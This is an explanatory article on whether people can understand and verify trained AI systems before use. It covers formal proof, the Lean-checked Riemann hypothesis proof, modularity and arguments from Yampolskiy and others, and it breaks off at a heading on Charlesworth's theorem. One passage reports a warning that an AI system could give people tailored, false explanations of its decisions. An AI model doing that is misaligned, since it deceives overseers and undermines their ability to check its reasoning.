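# Whether humans can understand and verify complex AI systems before they are used

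## What it means to understand a system and what it means to verify one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is comprehensible to the extent that a person, or a group of people with tools, can explain and predict what it does from knowledge of how it works. Verification is the separate task of showing that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers have usually been able to understand and verify machines fairly well before putting them to use. They can often do little of either with modern AI, because most of a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer. Researchers disagree about whether understanding and verification must become harder as systems approach humanlike intelligence, the ability to reason and act across roughly the range of problems a person can handle.

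### Written programs and trained networks

Conventional software consists of explicit instructions, whether a person or an AI model writes them. AI models now often do. A line such as "if the balance is smaller than the withdrawal, refuse" does one identifiable job, and a reader can find it, ask what it is for and change it.

A trained network is a large collection of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

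y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number. People choose the layout of the units, the training examples and a measure of error E. They do not choose the weights. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the error, and shifts the weight slightly that way: w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, with η a small step size. After enough repetitions the outputs come close to the wanted ones.

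No one decides what a given weight is for at any stage. Erden (2025) explains in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that the training procedure also works best with far more weights than the task needs, because the extra weights give it more ways to continue when it gets stuck. Each unit may react to hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the network has hardly any internal divisions. In nearly all earlier engineering, by contrast, a designer could remove one component to study or replace it.

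Access to every weight in a model does not explain its behavior. PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, had 540 billion weights. Someone who has them all can calculate the model's response to any input, but this only runs the model again. The calculation doesn't show which parts of the input mattered or how the model would respond to a different input. Erden calls this "total incomprehensibility". That is too strong as a general description, because interpretability research, which tries to explain trained networks by examining their internal workings, has found some structure in them. It is closer to the truth about what a network's makers understand on the day training ends.

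### Four grades of understanding

People use "understand" for several achievements that need not arrive together:

- knowing the training method, meaning the data, the error measure and the procedure that set the weights;
- knowing the job of each part;
- being able to predict what the system will do in cases nobody has tried;
- being able to say why a particular output occurred.

Understanding how a system works is different from being able to predict what it will do. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere very well but cannot forecast the weather on a given day two months ahead, while a dog owner can predict the dog fairly well without knowing anything about its neurons. Theorists also disagree about how much understanding requires. The computer scientist Donald Knuth required enough of it to teach the subject to a computer, while the philosopher Catherine Elgin allows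 understanding to rest on useful simplifications.

Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, describes an example from particle physics, where networks are trained to recognise top quarks, which are unstable particles, from the debris they leave when they decay. Physicists traditionally look for features that theory predicts, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. A network that learns from simulated data, with no theory built in, does significantly better. The physicists know exactly how they trained it and can measure how often it is right. They can extract a few familiar quantities from it that partly explain its success, but the network always outperforms those quantities alone, and they cannot explain the rest. Schwartz concludes that this gap will only widen, which is a forecast from one field, and that scientists should stop expecting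 explanations. The example does show that people can check a system's answers against known cases without understanding why it gives them.

Understanding can also be divided among many people, which is why the definition of comprehensibility mentions groups. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, argued in a 2019 talk that nobody has ever known the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in full detail, according to Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*. Mathematicians accept the proof anyway, largely because senior colleagues vouch for it. Buzzard considered this a weakness and wanted computers to check proofs.

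### Specification, testing, proof and validation

A drinks machine that gives change can illustrate the basic terms used in checking a system. Suppose all prices are multiples of 5 cents and the machine holds coins of 5, 10, 20 and 50 cents and of 1 and 2 euros. Its specification might be that whenever the customer pays at least the price, the machine returns coins worth exactly the payment minus the price. The program starts with the change due, releases the largest coin that does not exceed it, subtracts that coin's value and repeats until no change is due.

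Testing means running a system on chosen cases and inferring how it will behave on others. For example, an engineer testing a vending machine pays 2 euros for a drink that costs 1.35 and gets 50, 10 and 5 cents in change. If a few hundred more payments also give the right change, the engineer can reasonably infer that the rest will too, but the tests don't prove it.

A formal proof is a derivation that a computer can check step by step, and it can cover all payments at once. Let d be the value of the coins dropped so far and r the amount still owed. At the start, d + r equals the payment minus the price. Dropping a coin moves its value from r to d, so the sum never changes. Because r is always a multiple of 5, some coin fits while r is above zero, and each coin lowers r by at least 5 cents. The program therefore stops, with r = 0 and d equal to the correct change. Showing that this program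 stops was easy. The halting problem is the general question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, but it can still be possible to prove the answer for a particular program.

Testing and proof are both ways to verify a system, though they give very different degrees of assurance. Validation, by contrast, means checking whether the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real purpose in the real setting. For example, a machine might be proved to give correct change on the assumption that it always has coins of every value. If it runs out of 10-cent coins by noon in a busy station, customers lose money even though the proof contains no error.

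Engineers often mix these methods. According to the website of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, Amazon Web Services does this with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers build a working model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the production code alongside the model and look for differences. The proof covers only the model, so the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

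### Where understanding and verification come apart

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | A short sorting routine | A parachute that a stranger packed |
| Not understood | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean | A large trained network, for the most part |

A simple sorting routine takes the items of a list one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. A student can explain every line, predict the result for any list and prove that the routine works. Even for a routine this simple, a specification that requires only that the output be in order is too weak, because a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

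A person can understand how parachutes work without knowing whether a particular one will open, because that depends on how someone folded it. Understanding how a type of system works is not enough to verify a particular copy unless someone also inspects that copy.

A large trained network is, for the most part, neither understood nor verified. Its makers know how it was trained and have test results, and researchers have explained some of its parts, but they have no complete account of how it works and usually no exact specification to check it against.

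### A proof that computers have checked and nobody has read through

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines in total. Reading them at one line a second, without stopping, would take 197 days.

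A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The statement works through four questions that Buzzard had posed on 12 November for any proof of this sort, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* recounts.

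Verifying the proof involves checking that the statement is the right one, that the code compiles, and that the code proves that statement rather than a similar one. The theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted. In ordinary notation, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.

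The last question is whether the proof is valid. In Lean, a large outer program translates whatever a person or a model writes into a minimal formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation step by step. Xataka likens the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether a company's accounts balance without knowing its business. Kernels can have bugs, so programmers have written several in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

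Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the individual checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). It reports that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the files assume the result somewhere. An independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Older releases of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, but the current release of con-leche accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and found no errors, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The theorems include the analogous hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

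Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* explains. Here that meant reading one line and the definitions behind it. Human refereeing has been less conclusive on much shorter proofs. After four years reviewing a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees were only 99% certain it was correct, and its author spent from 2003 to 2014 getting a computer to check it.

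Understanding of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis lags far behind verification. In a footnote to the announcement, Alpöge admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Mathematicians do have some knowledge of the parts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and explains what each does. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in classical terms, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

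Some of the length was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later wrote "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewriting of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000. Rubinstein's checks of the compact version finished the next day, and six kernels accepted it. A determined person could get through 76,000 lines, so length was no longer the obstacle, but the rewriting did not supply the missing explanation. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that even a shortened computer proof differs from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

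De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. The Lean files don't currently meet that definition, but this objection is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true. People can sometimes come to understand a proof produced by AI. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already worked through and explained an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

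This case is encouraging for AI systems only up to a point. Computers could verify a proof that nobody understood because the specification was exact, fit on one line and existed before the proof did. Nobody has such a specification of what a general-purpose assistant must and must not do. An AI system also keeps encountering new situations after it has been checked, whereas a proof stays the same.

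### Why the time before use matters

If a drinks machine gives 20 cents too little change, the owner can refund the customer and correct the program, so it makes sense to learn from use. A parachutist does not have that option, and neither do the people near an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. When a failure cannot be undone, the evidence that a system works has to exist before its first use. With trained networks, a defect that the checks miss also affects every copy at once, because all copies have the same weights.

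A system may also be used under different conditions from those it was checked under, as happened at the station. The top-quark network learned from simulated collisions, and a good score on more simulated collisions doesn't show how well it would do with a real detector. Erden mentions household robots, whose tasks depend on the owner and can't all be listed in advance. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, and for this reason it always refers to a stated use. Anyone who moves the system to a different setting has to check again which parts of the argument still hold.

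## The argument that humanlike intelligence is harder to comprehend than large software

The source code of a modern operating system runs to tens of millions of lines, and programmers maintain it anyway. Several researchers doubt that people could follow a system with humanlike intelligence in the same way, even one that took up no more room. The case for their doubt has four premises:

1. People comprehend large software by its parts, because each part has a stated job and affects the others only through a narrow interface.
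2. A system with humanlike intelligence has no such parts, because training or evolution produced it.
3. No short theory of the system can stand in for the missing parts.
4. Human memory, attention and lifetimes are bounded.

The conclusion is that such a system is less comprehensible than conventional software of equal or greater size.

Limits on human memory and lifespan don't by themselves show that humanlike intelligence is harder to comprehend than large software, since they apply equally to people who read software. They matter because nobody can hold a large system in mind all at once, so a reader has to go through it piece by piece or find a summary that can substitute for doing so. If the argument is right, a reader can't do either with a humanlike system.

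### Understanding a large system by its parts

A file system is the part of an operating system that keeps track of where files are stored on a disk. Other programs use it through an interface, which is a short list of requests to open, read or write a file. A programmer who wants to change how files are arranged on the disk has to keep supporting those requests, but doesn't need to know how a browser or a word processor works.

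In a 1962 essay, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links inside its components are strong and the links between components are weak. His example was a building with a perfectly insulated outer wall, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, but the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. After the first few hours, an observer needs only one thermometer per room.

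Solving the parts of a problem separately can take far less work than solving them together. The University of Colorado's *Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, includes Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred positions. A thief who has to guess whole combinations needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief can solve one dial at a time, which takes about fifty attempts per dial, or 500 in all.

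Simon warned that complex systems without this structure may largely "escape our observation and our understanding" (quoted in *Simon on complexity*, 2013). His reason, according to a summary of the essay, *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, was that analysing such a system would mean following so many interactions between its elementary parts that memory and computing power would run out. He also raised the possibility that the world looks full of tidy parts because people overlook whatever lacks them. According to a later commentary, *The architecture of complexity*, the connections that cut across the parts may matter more than Simon hoped.

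Programmers have an advantage over scientists here. They can refuse to build what they cannot divide.

### Lines of code and weights

In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology writer sk measured a test release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, on 30 June 2026. Its files took up 1.6 gigabytes and had 43.2 million lines. About 32.4 million of those were code, and most of the rest were comments and blank lines. Reading every line at one a second, without stopping, would take 500 days.

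Kimi K3, a current trained network that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers, according to *Kimi K3*, the model description from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about the same size. Reading Kimi K3's weights at one a second would take about 89,000 years.

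The network is about 65,000 times as large as the kernel by these counts, but about 900 times as large by storage, because each weight takes up only four bits, for a total of 1.4 terabytes. Neither ratio measures how much harder the network is to comprehend. A line of code contains names that a programmer chose, and a reader can often work out what it is for. It can also set off thousands of other lines or repeat a step a million times. A weight is one factor in one sum, and the same number elsewhere in the network would have a different effect. Scientific American compares this with the brain, where memory lies in the strength of many connections rather than at one address, as in a database.

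Counting explicit instructions reverses the order. Kimi K3 is then much smaller than Linux, because a network's layers repeat a few kinds of step and need only a short program to run them. The phrase "equal or greater size" in the argument therefore has no single meaning. It is more useful to compare how much someone has to read to answer a given question about each system. A few hundred lines are often enough for the kernel, but usually nobody can say in advance which weights would be enough for a trained network.

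### Nobody comprehends a whole operating system

More than 2,000 developers contributed to version 7.1 of the kernel, and almost certainly none of them had read all of it. The largest driver, which operates AMD's graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines of code. If nobody comprehends the kernel, the argument seems to compare two things that are both incomprehensible.

Concern about incomprehensible software predates Linux. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, Rosenberg (1980) described large programs whose operation people could hardly explain, predict or trace, but whose output they trusted anyway. Rosenberg also pointed out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

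That point also answers most of the objection. The people who maintain the kernel understand it as a group. When a network card stops working, someone can find the driver, read it and usually explain the fault without knowing anything about the graphics code. Much of the kernel is drivers for hardware that a given user doesn't own, and many load only when that hardware is present. Kimi K3 also uses only a fraction of its weights at a time, about 104 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), but no maintainer can say what those weights are for.

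Even when each part of a large program has a maintainer who understands it, faults can arise from an interaction between two parts whose maintainers each understand only their own. Rosenberg observed that some systems grow by patches, with no well-formed theory behind the design, until nobody can be said to have written them. Software is comprehensible to the extent that its makers keep its parts separate, and some software is much less comprehensible than Linux.

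Knowing what every part of a program does doesn't always explain its output. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was conventional software, and its programmers knew what each piece of code did. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* notes that someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. The reason for the move is a search through millions of positions. The programmers could still say a good deal about how the program would behave in general, such as that it would never move a bishop like a knight, because they could point to the code that generated its moves.

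### What training and evolution leave behind

The premise that trained or evolved systems have no parts is too strong. Simon thought that evolution favours parts, because a complex system arises much faster from stable pieces than all at once. Animals, for example, have hearts and livers. Physiologists had to find out what these organs were for, but could then study the heart without first understanding the liver.

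It is less clear that training has the same tendency. Gradient descent adjusts the weights together, without having to finish one piece before starting the next, and keeps whatever reduces the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the result in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that the machinery behind a single behaviour of a language model might occur in a thousand different places, so that the model behaves similarly in similar cases for many unrelated reasons.

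Some networks do have visible divisions. In nearly every layer, Kimi K3 has 896 blocks of weights known as experts, and a selector sends each token to 16 of them. The experts have boundaries, as software modules do, but despite their name they have no stated functions, such as handling grammar or chemistry. The designers chose only their number and size, and training determined what each one does. Moonshot's figures imply that a single expert has about 33 million weights, roughly as many as the whole Linux kernel has lines of code.

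Researchers may still discover what a piece of a network does even if nobody stated its job, and they have done so in small cases. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a small network that turned out to do addition in an unusual way. The premise also doesn't tie the lack of stated jobs to intelligence. That lack follows from how people currently build AI, and it would not apply to a humanlike system that somebody wrote by hand, though nobody has managed to write one.

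### General principles or a pile of special cases

A system without recognisable parts could still be comprehensible if a short theory explained it. Physicists cannot follow every molecule in a gas, but they can work out most of what they want to know from a law relating pressure, volume and temperature. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) examines whether intelligence has laws of this kind.

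The intelligibility of intelligence here means how far a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence. The AI pioneer John McCarthy was at one extreme, expecting that human-level AI would need a few conceptual breakthroughs on the scale of Einstein's and Maxwell's, followed by a smaller engineering project. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are at the other extreme. They compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of specialized tools that evolution added one at a time.

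To judge whether intelligence rests on general principles or on many separate tricks, Salamon and colleagues ask how hard it is to increase intelligence once some exists. They compare it with the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the thousands of numbers in the second. If intelligence were like that, every gain would need new tricks, so no small mutation could raise it by much. If it rested on general principles, evolution might increase it by adding copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding more circuits of the same design.

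Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was something like a flatworm, so complex learning seems to have evolved fairly easily from that starting point.

Other evidence in the paper is less favourable to general principles. Nervous systems may have required a very unlikely coincidence, and people would not be here to notice if it hadn't happened. Humans are excellent at the seeing and navigating their ancestors needed but poor at long mental arithmetic. This suggests that specialized abilities evolve more easily than general ones and that the mind uses them to imitate general thought, for example by picturing abstract ideas. The record of AI up to 2010 was also mixed, with some progress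 coming from general methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts bear on one another, and some from special tricks such as PageRank, Google's rule for ranking web pages.

Salamon and colleagues conclude that this evidence, which they call extremely preliminary, "weakly" suggests that intelligence is relatively intelligible. Even that conclusion may be too strong. A brain that relies on many special tricks could also benefit from being larger, so the correlation with size doesn't rule out such tricks. And even if complex learning evolved several times, the results could still be hard to explain.

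Events since 2010 partly support both sides. The paper predicted that if AI design was intelligible, progress would come through conceptual breakthroughs, and people might be able to build transparent systems that were demonstrably safe. If it was not, progress would come from black-box methods too complicated for proofs. In practice, AI has come a very long way using a short, general recipe, gradient descent applied to stacks of similar layers, which produces black-box systems. A single scale of intelligibility can't describe an intelligible recipe whose products mostly aren't intelligible.

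The view of intelligence as a Swiss army knife, a collection of special-purpose tools, also creates a difficulty for the four-premise argument. A collection of special cases has no short theory, but it may well have parts that people can understand separately. The Linux kernel is largely such a collection, since it contains a separate driver for each kind of hardware, and people cope with it by reading the driver they need. Evidence for the Swiss army knife view therefore supports the premise that intelligence has no short theory, but weakens the premise that it has no separable parts. The argument requires the special cases to be hard to separate as well as numerous. They may be hard to separate in trained networks, but this doesn't follow from their number.

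### "Probably" understandable

In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably," though they are known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

One of their reasons is historical. Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for living things, and the physicist Lord Kelvin still held a version of this view in 1903. Biochemistry proved them wrong. This history is encouraging, but it includes only puzzles that people eventually solved, and understanding how something works doesn't always make it possible to predict, as with the weather.

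Their argument from regularity is stronger. A bee's brain equips it to build hives but not dams. Humans invented agriculture and nuclear reactors with brains that evolved while people were chipping handaxes, without growing a new region for each invention. Something in those brains must work across many tasks, so there is something regular for scientists to find. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with fire. People came to understand what fire is, how to start it and how to use it, even though no two logs burn alike and perhaps nobody will ever predict which splinter becomes the first ember to float west.

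They also point out that computer scientists and statisticians have already worked out exact definitions of simplicity and of how well evidence fits a hypothesis. By that definition of simplicity, the equations of electromagnetism are simpler than "my neighbour is a witch", even though the claim about the witch sounds simpler in ordinary speech.

None of this makes present systems comprehensible. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a model like ChatGPT must have a short, complete description, and they think such models might stay obscure after decades of study. They conclude that developers should not scale up this kind of system to superhuman intelligence. So they reject the premise that no short theory is possible as applied to intelligence in general, but partly accept it as applied to the systems companies build. They also give no date by which a science of intelligence would mature, and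 one that took two centuries would not help someone who has to decide next month whether to use a system.

### A multiplier made of a trillion facts

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, defends the strongest form of the premise about theory, that nobody will ever have a manageable theory of a large network, however clever future engineers or AI systems become.

Worden's example is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in a very large table of unknown origin. If an engineer tries 120 multiplications and gets the right answer each time, this shows only that those 120 entries are right, because the only available theory of the program is the table itself. The maker of a pocket calculator, by contrast, has a short account of how it multiplies, can prove that the method works for any pair of numbers, and uses tests to check the account. Worden says a theory of a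 trained network would be like the table, a catalogue of billions of weights that could be used only by running the network.

The table shows that size alone doesn't determine how hard something is to understand. If it covers every pair of numbers below a million, it has a trillion entries, fewer than Kimi K3 has weights. If every entry is right, the rule "the entry for a and b is a × b" describes the whole table. If a random 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the shortest full description also needs a list of ten billion exceptions. The two tables are the same size and look alike to someone who samples a few entries, but one is more regular than the other. Worden's engineer doesn't yet know how regular the table's contents are.

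A catalogue is one theory of the network, but there is some reason to expect another. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are 160,000²⁰, or more than 10¹⁰⁴, possible inputs that are only 20 tokens long. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the model's weights, so the network can't be storing a separate answer for each. The same weights have to serve many inputs, and they can only do this well if the inputs share patterns that the weights use. A theory of the network would describe those patterns.

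A theory of humanlike intelligence might still be very long. Yudkowsky, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), distinguishes two uses of "impossible". It can mean that somebody has proved from stated assumptions that the thing cannot be done, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Worden presents his claim as a proven impossibility, but the reasons he has given support only the second meaning.

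### A learner that fits in a hundred lines

At the opposite extreme from the table is a learning method that is very general and very short. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed to predict any sequence of data by considering every possible program that could have produced it. For a sequence x of zeros and ones, the method computes

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. It then estimates the probability that the next digit is 1 as M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence with a 1 added. Short programs count for much more than long ones. If only two programs fit the data so far, one 20 bits long that continues with 0 and one 30 bits long that continues with 1, the odds in favour of 0 are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

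Given enough data, this method predicts at least as well as any predictor a computer could run. Salamon and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind fit easily in 100 lines of Python code. But they need infinite computing power to work in full, so their existence doesn't show that an equally general algorithm could run on real machines. Part of the difficulty is that some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and no algorithm can identify them all (the halting problem).

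A student could understand all hundred lines and still not know what the program would predict after it had processed a library. The same lines would favour different programs after processing weather records than after processing chess games. To find out why it predicted rain tomorrow, someone would have to examine the programs that had survived, which could be long and strange.

The premise that no short theory exists is therefore false of how a system learns, since Solomonoff's method has a short theory and so, to a large extent, does the training of modern networks. The premise is much more plausible when applied to what the system has learned. Part of what a humanlike system knows is a long list, such as the hundreds of irregular verbs in French, which no principle generates in full. Mathematical results known as the No Free Lunch theorems also support this version of the premise. With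 limited data, one learner can do better than another only if its guesses happen to suit the world it is in, so a good part of a trained system's success comes from the world rather than from the method.

Conventional software can also contain long lists. A dictionary program may hold a million entries, but its programmer keeps them in a database, separate from the instructions, where anyone can look one up. A trained network stores facts and procedures in the same weights. The network is harder to read than the dictionary program more because of this mixture than because of the amount of knowledge it contains. The mixture also makes understanding the learning method a poor substitute for understanding the trained network.

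### How much a bounded reader can follow

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, emphasizes the limits of human understanding. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes two claims about advanced AI. Unexplainability is the claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The paper also cites a theorem by Charlesworth about whether people could comprehend software with full human-level intelligence.

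Yampolskiy illustrates unexplainability with a network that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be readable, but he considers it inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed to the decision.

Yampolskiy's dilemma does not arise in some cases. Suppose the network adds up a score and refuses anyone below zero. An applicant's low income and missed payments together contribute −80, and the other 98 facts could contribute at most +50, so those two facts are enough to guarantee a refusal. An explanation citing them is short and completely accurate about this decision, although it leaves out most of the calculation. But if the facts interact, so that the effect of a missed payment depends on forty other entries,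 there may be no small set of facts that determines the decision, and then the dilemma is real.

He backs up the claim with an argument from data compression, treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the model that keeps everything relevant to the decision. But there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. This counting argument is correct, but it applies equally to English prose, which compresses very well because it is far from random. The argument shows that some possible decisions have no short explanation. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether its decisions are among them.

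Yampolskiy replies that an AI system could make only decisions it can explain, but it would then have to pass over better ones. The network that recognises top quarks is an example, since it outperforms the familiar quantities that physicists can extract from it. The loss in performance would probably vary from task to task.

Yampolskiy's argument about finite minds is more sweeping. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. He concludes from the pigeonhole principle that no human could fully understand those minds. If there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Likewise, at least two states of the larger mind would have to correspond to the same state of the human mind.

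The argument shows that a person cannot have a separate mental state for every state of a larger system, but understanding seldom requires that. A mechanical counter, like the one that shows a car's mileage, has more states than a brain if it has enough wheels. Yet a child who knows that each wheel moves the next one forward as it passes from 9 to 0 understands the counter, however long it is. If "fully understand" means holding every possible reading in mind, then nobody fully understands the counter, and the argument can't show that AI is any harder to comprehend than ordinary machinery.

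Understanding a system usually involves leaving out some of its details. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. A mechanic's model of it omits individual atoms and doesn't predict what happens once the teeth have worn down, but it predicts exactly how the gears turn while they mesh properly, and the mechanic knows where the model stops applying. A good theory of a trained network would also need to make exact predictions within known limits. Researchers do not yet have such a theory for any large AI model.

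How hard a system is to understand depends much more on how many things a reader has to consider together than on how many states it has. Yampolskiy gives human short-term memory as about seven items. Paper, computers and colleagues extend it, which is how 2,000 people can work on one kernel, but they help most when the work can be divided. A thousand people can each read a different driver, but they can't divide up the work of understanding a calculation in which every part affects every other. Yampolskiy also warns that an AI system could supply its own explanations, tailored to what a particular listener finds convincing, and that these might be false. Such explanations don't overcome the limit on what people can consider together unless people can check them by other means.

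### The human brain as a test case

People understand the human brain, the original example of humanlike intelligence, less well than they understand Linux. Neuroscientists know a lot about single neurons, and anyone can understand that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that an enormous amount is missing between these two levels of explanation. Researchers can link some functions to regions of the brain, but neither they nor the speaker can give the steps by which the brain produces a sentence. Yampolskiy points out that people cannot explain how they recognise a face, and that patients in split-brain experiments, whose brain halves surgeons had disconnected, made up reasons for what they had just done.

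This is what the four-premise argument predicts, but it doesn't show which premise is responsible. The brain may have no short theory, or scientists may not have found it yet. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the second explanation and mention people with amnesia who tell the same joke again and again, word for word. This repetition suggests an orderly process that someone could in principle trace. Researchers also can't test whether intelligence itself is the obstacle, because they would need a humanlike system that somebody designed in parts, and none is available. For now the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's, that large systems produced by training or evolution are harder to comprehend than software that people have kept divided into parts, whether or not the systems are intelligent.

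People trust pilots and surgeons without understanding how their brains work. A mother can often predict her child's behaviour better than any formal model of the brain can, but she relies on having known the child for years and having a similar mind. People who must approve a new AI system before its first use have at most its test results and some experience with earlier models, and they have much less reason to assume that the system works like a human mind.

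## Charlesworth's theorem on comprehending software as capable as oneself

Yampolskiy's claim that people could not fully comprehend advanced AI rests partly on a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth of the University of Richmond. Yampolskiy quotes one of the questions that Charlesworth was trying to answer: "If [full human-level intelligence] software can exist, could humans understand it?" Charlesworth published the Comprehensibility Theorem in a mathematical logic journal in 2006. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explained it to AI researchers. For clarity, he removed the word "understand" from the theorem's statement, since the proof concerns only what an agent can deduce about a program.

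### Halting problems as a measure of ability

The halting problem is undecidable in general, but particular cases have answers, and some are very hard to find. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A program can look for a counterexample by trying every combination of numbers up to 3, then up to 4, and so on, and stop only if it finds one. The program is fewer than two dozen lines long, yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it never stops.

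Fermat asserted in 1637 that no such numbers exist, so he would have given the right answer about the program. But he published no proof, and Charlesworth counts only Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, as a correct deduction.

Many other famous problems have this form. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, mentions that Alan Turing ran programs that searched for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was unsolved when Charlesworth wrote, but the proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows that such a search can never succeed. Mathematicians also generally assume that every provable statement has a formal proof from the axioms of set theory. A program can check all possible proofs in order and stop when it finds one of a given conjecture, so proving the conjecture amounts to showing that this program halts.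 Charlesworth therefore uses halting problems to measure ability. A generally intelligent agent should do well at them, although an agent that does well at them need not be intelligent in other ways.

### What the theorem states

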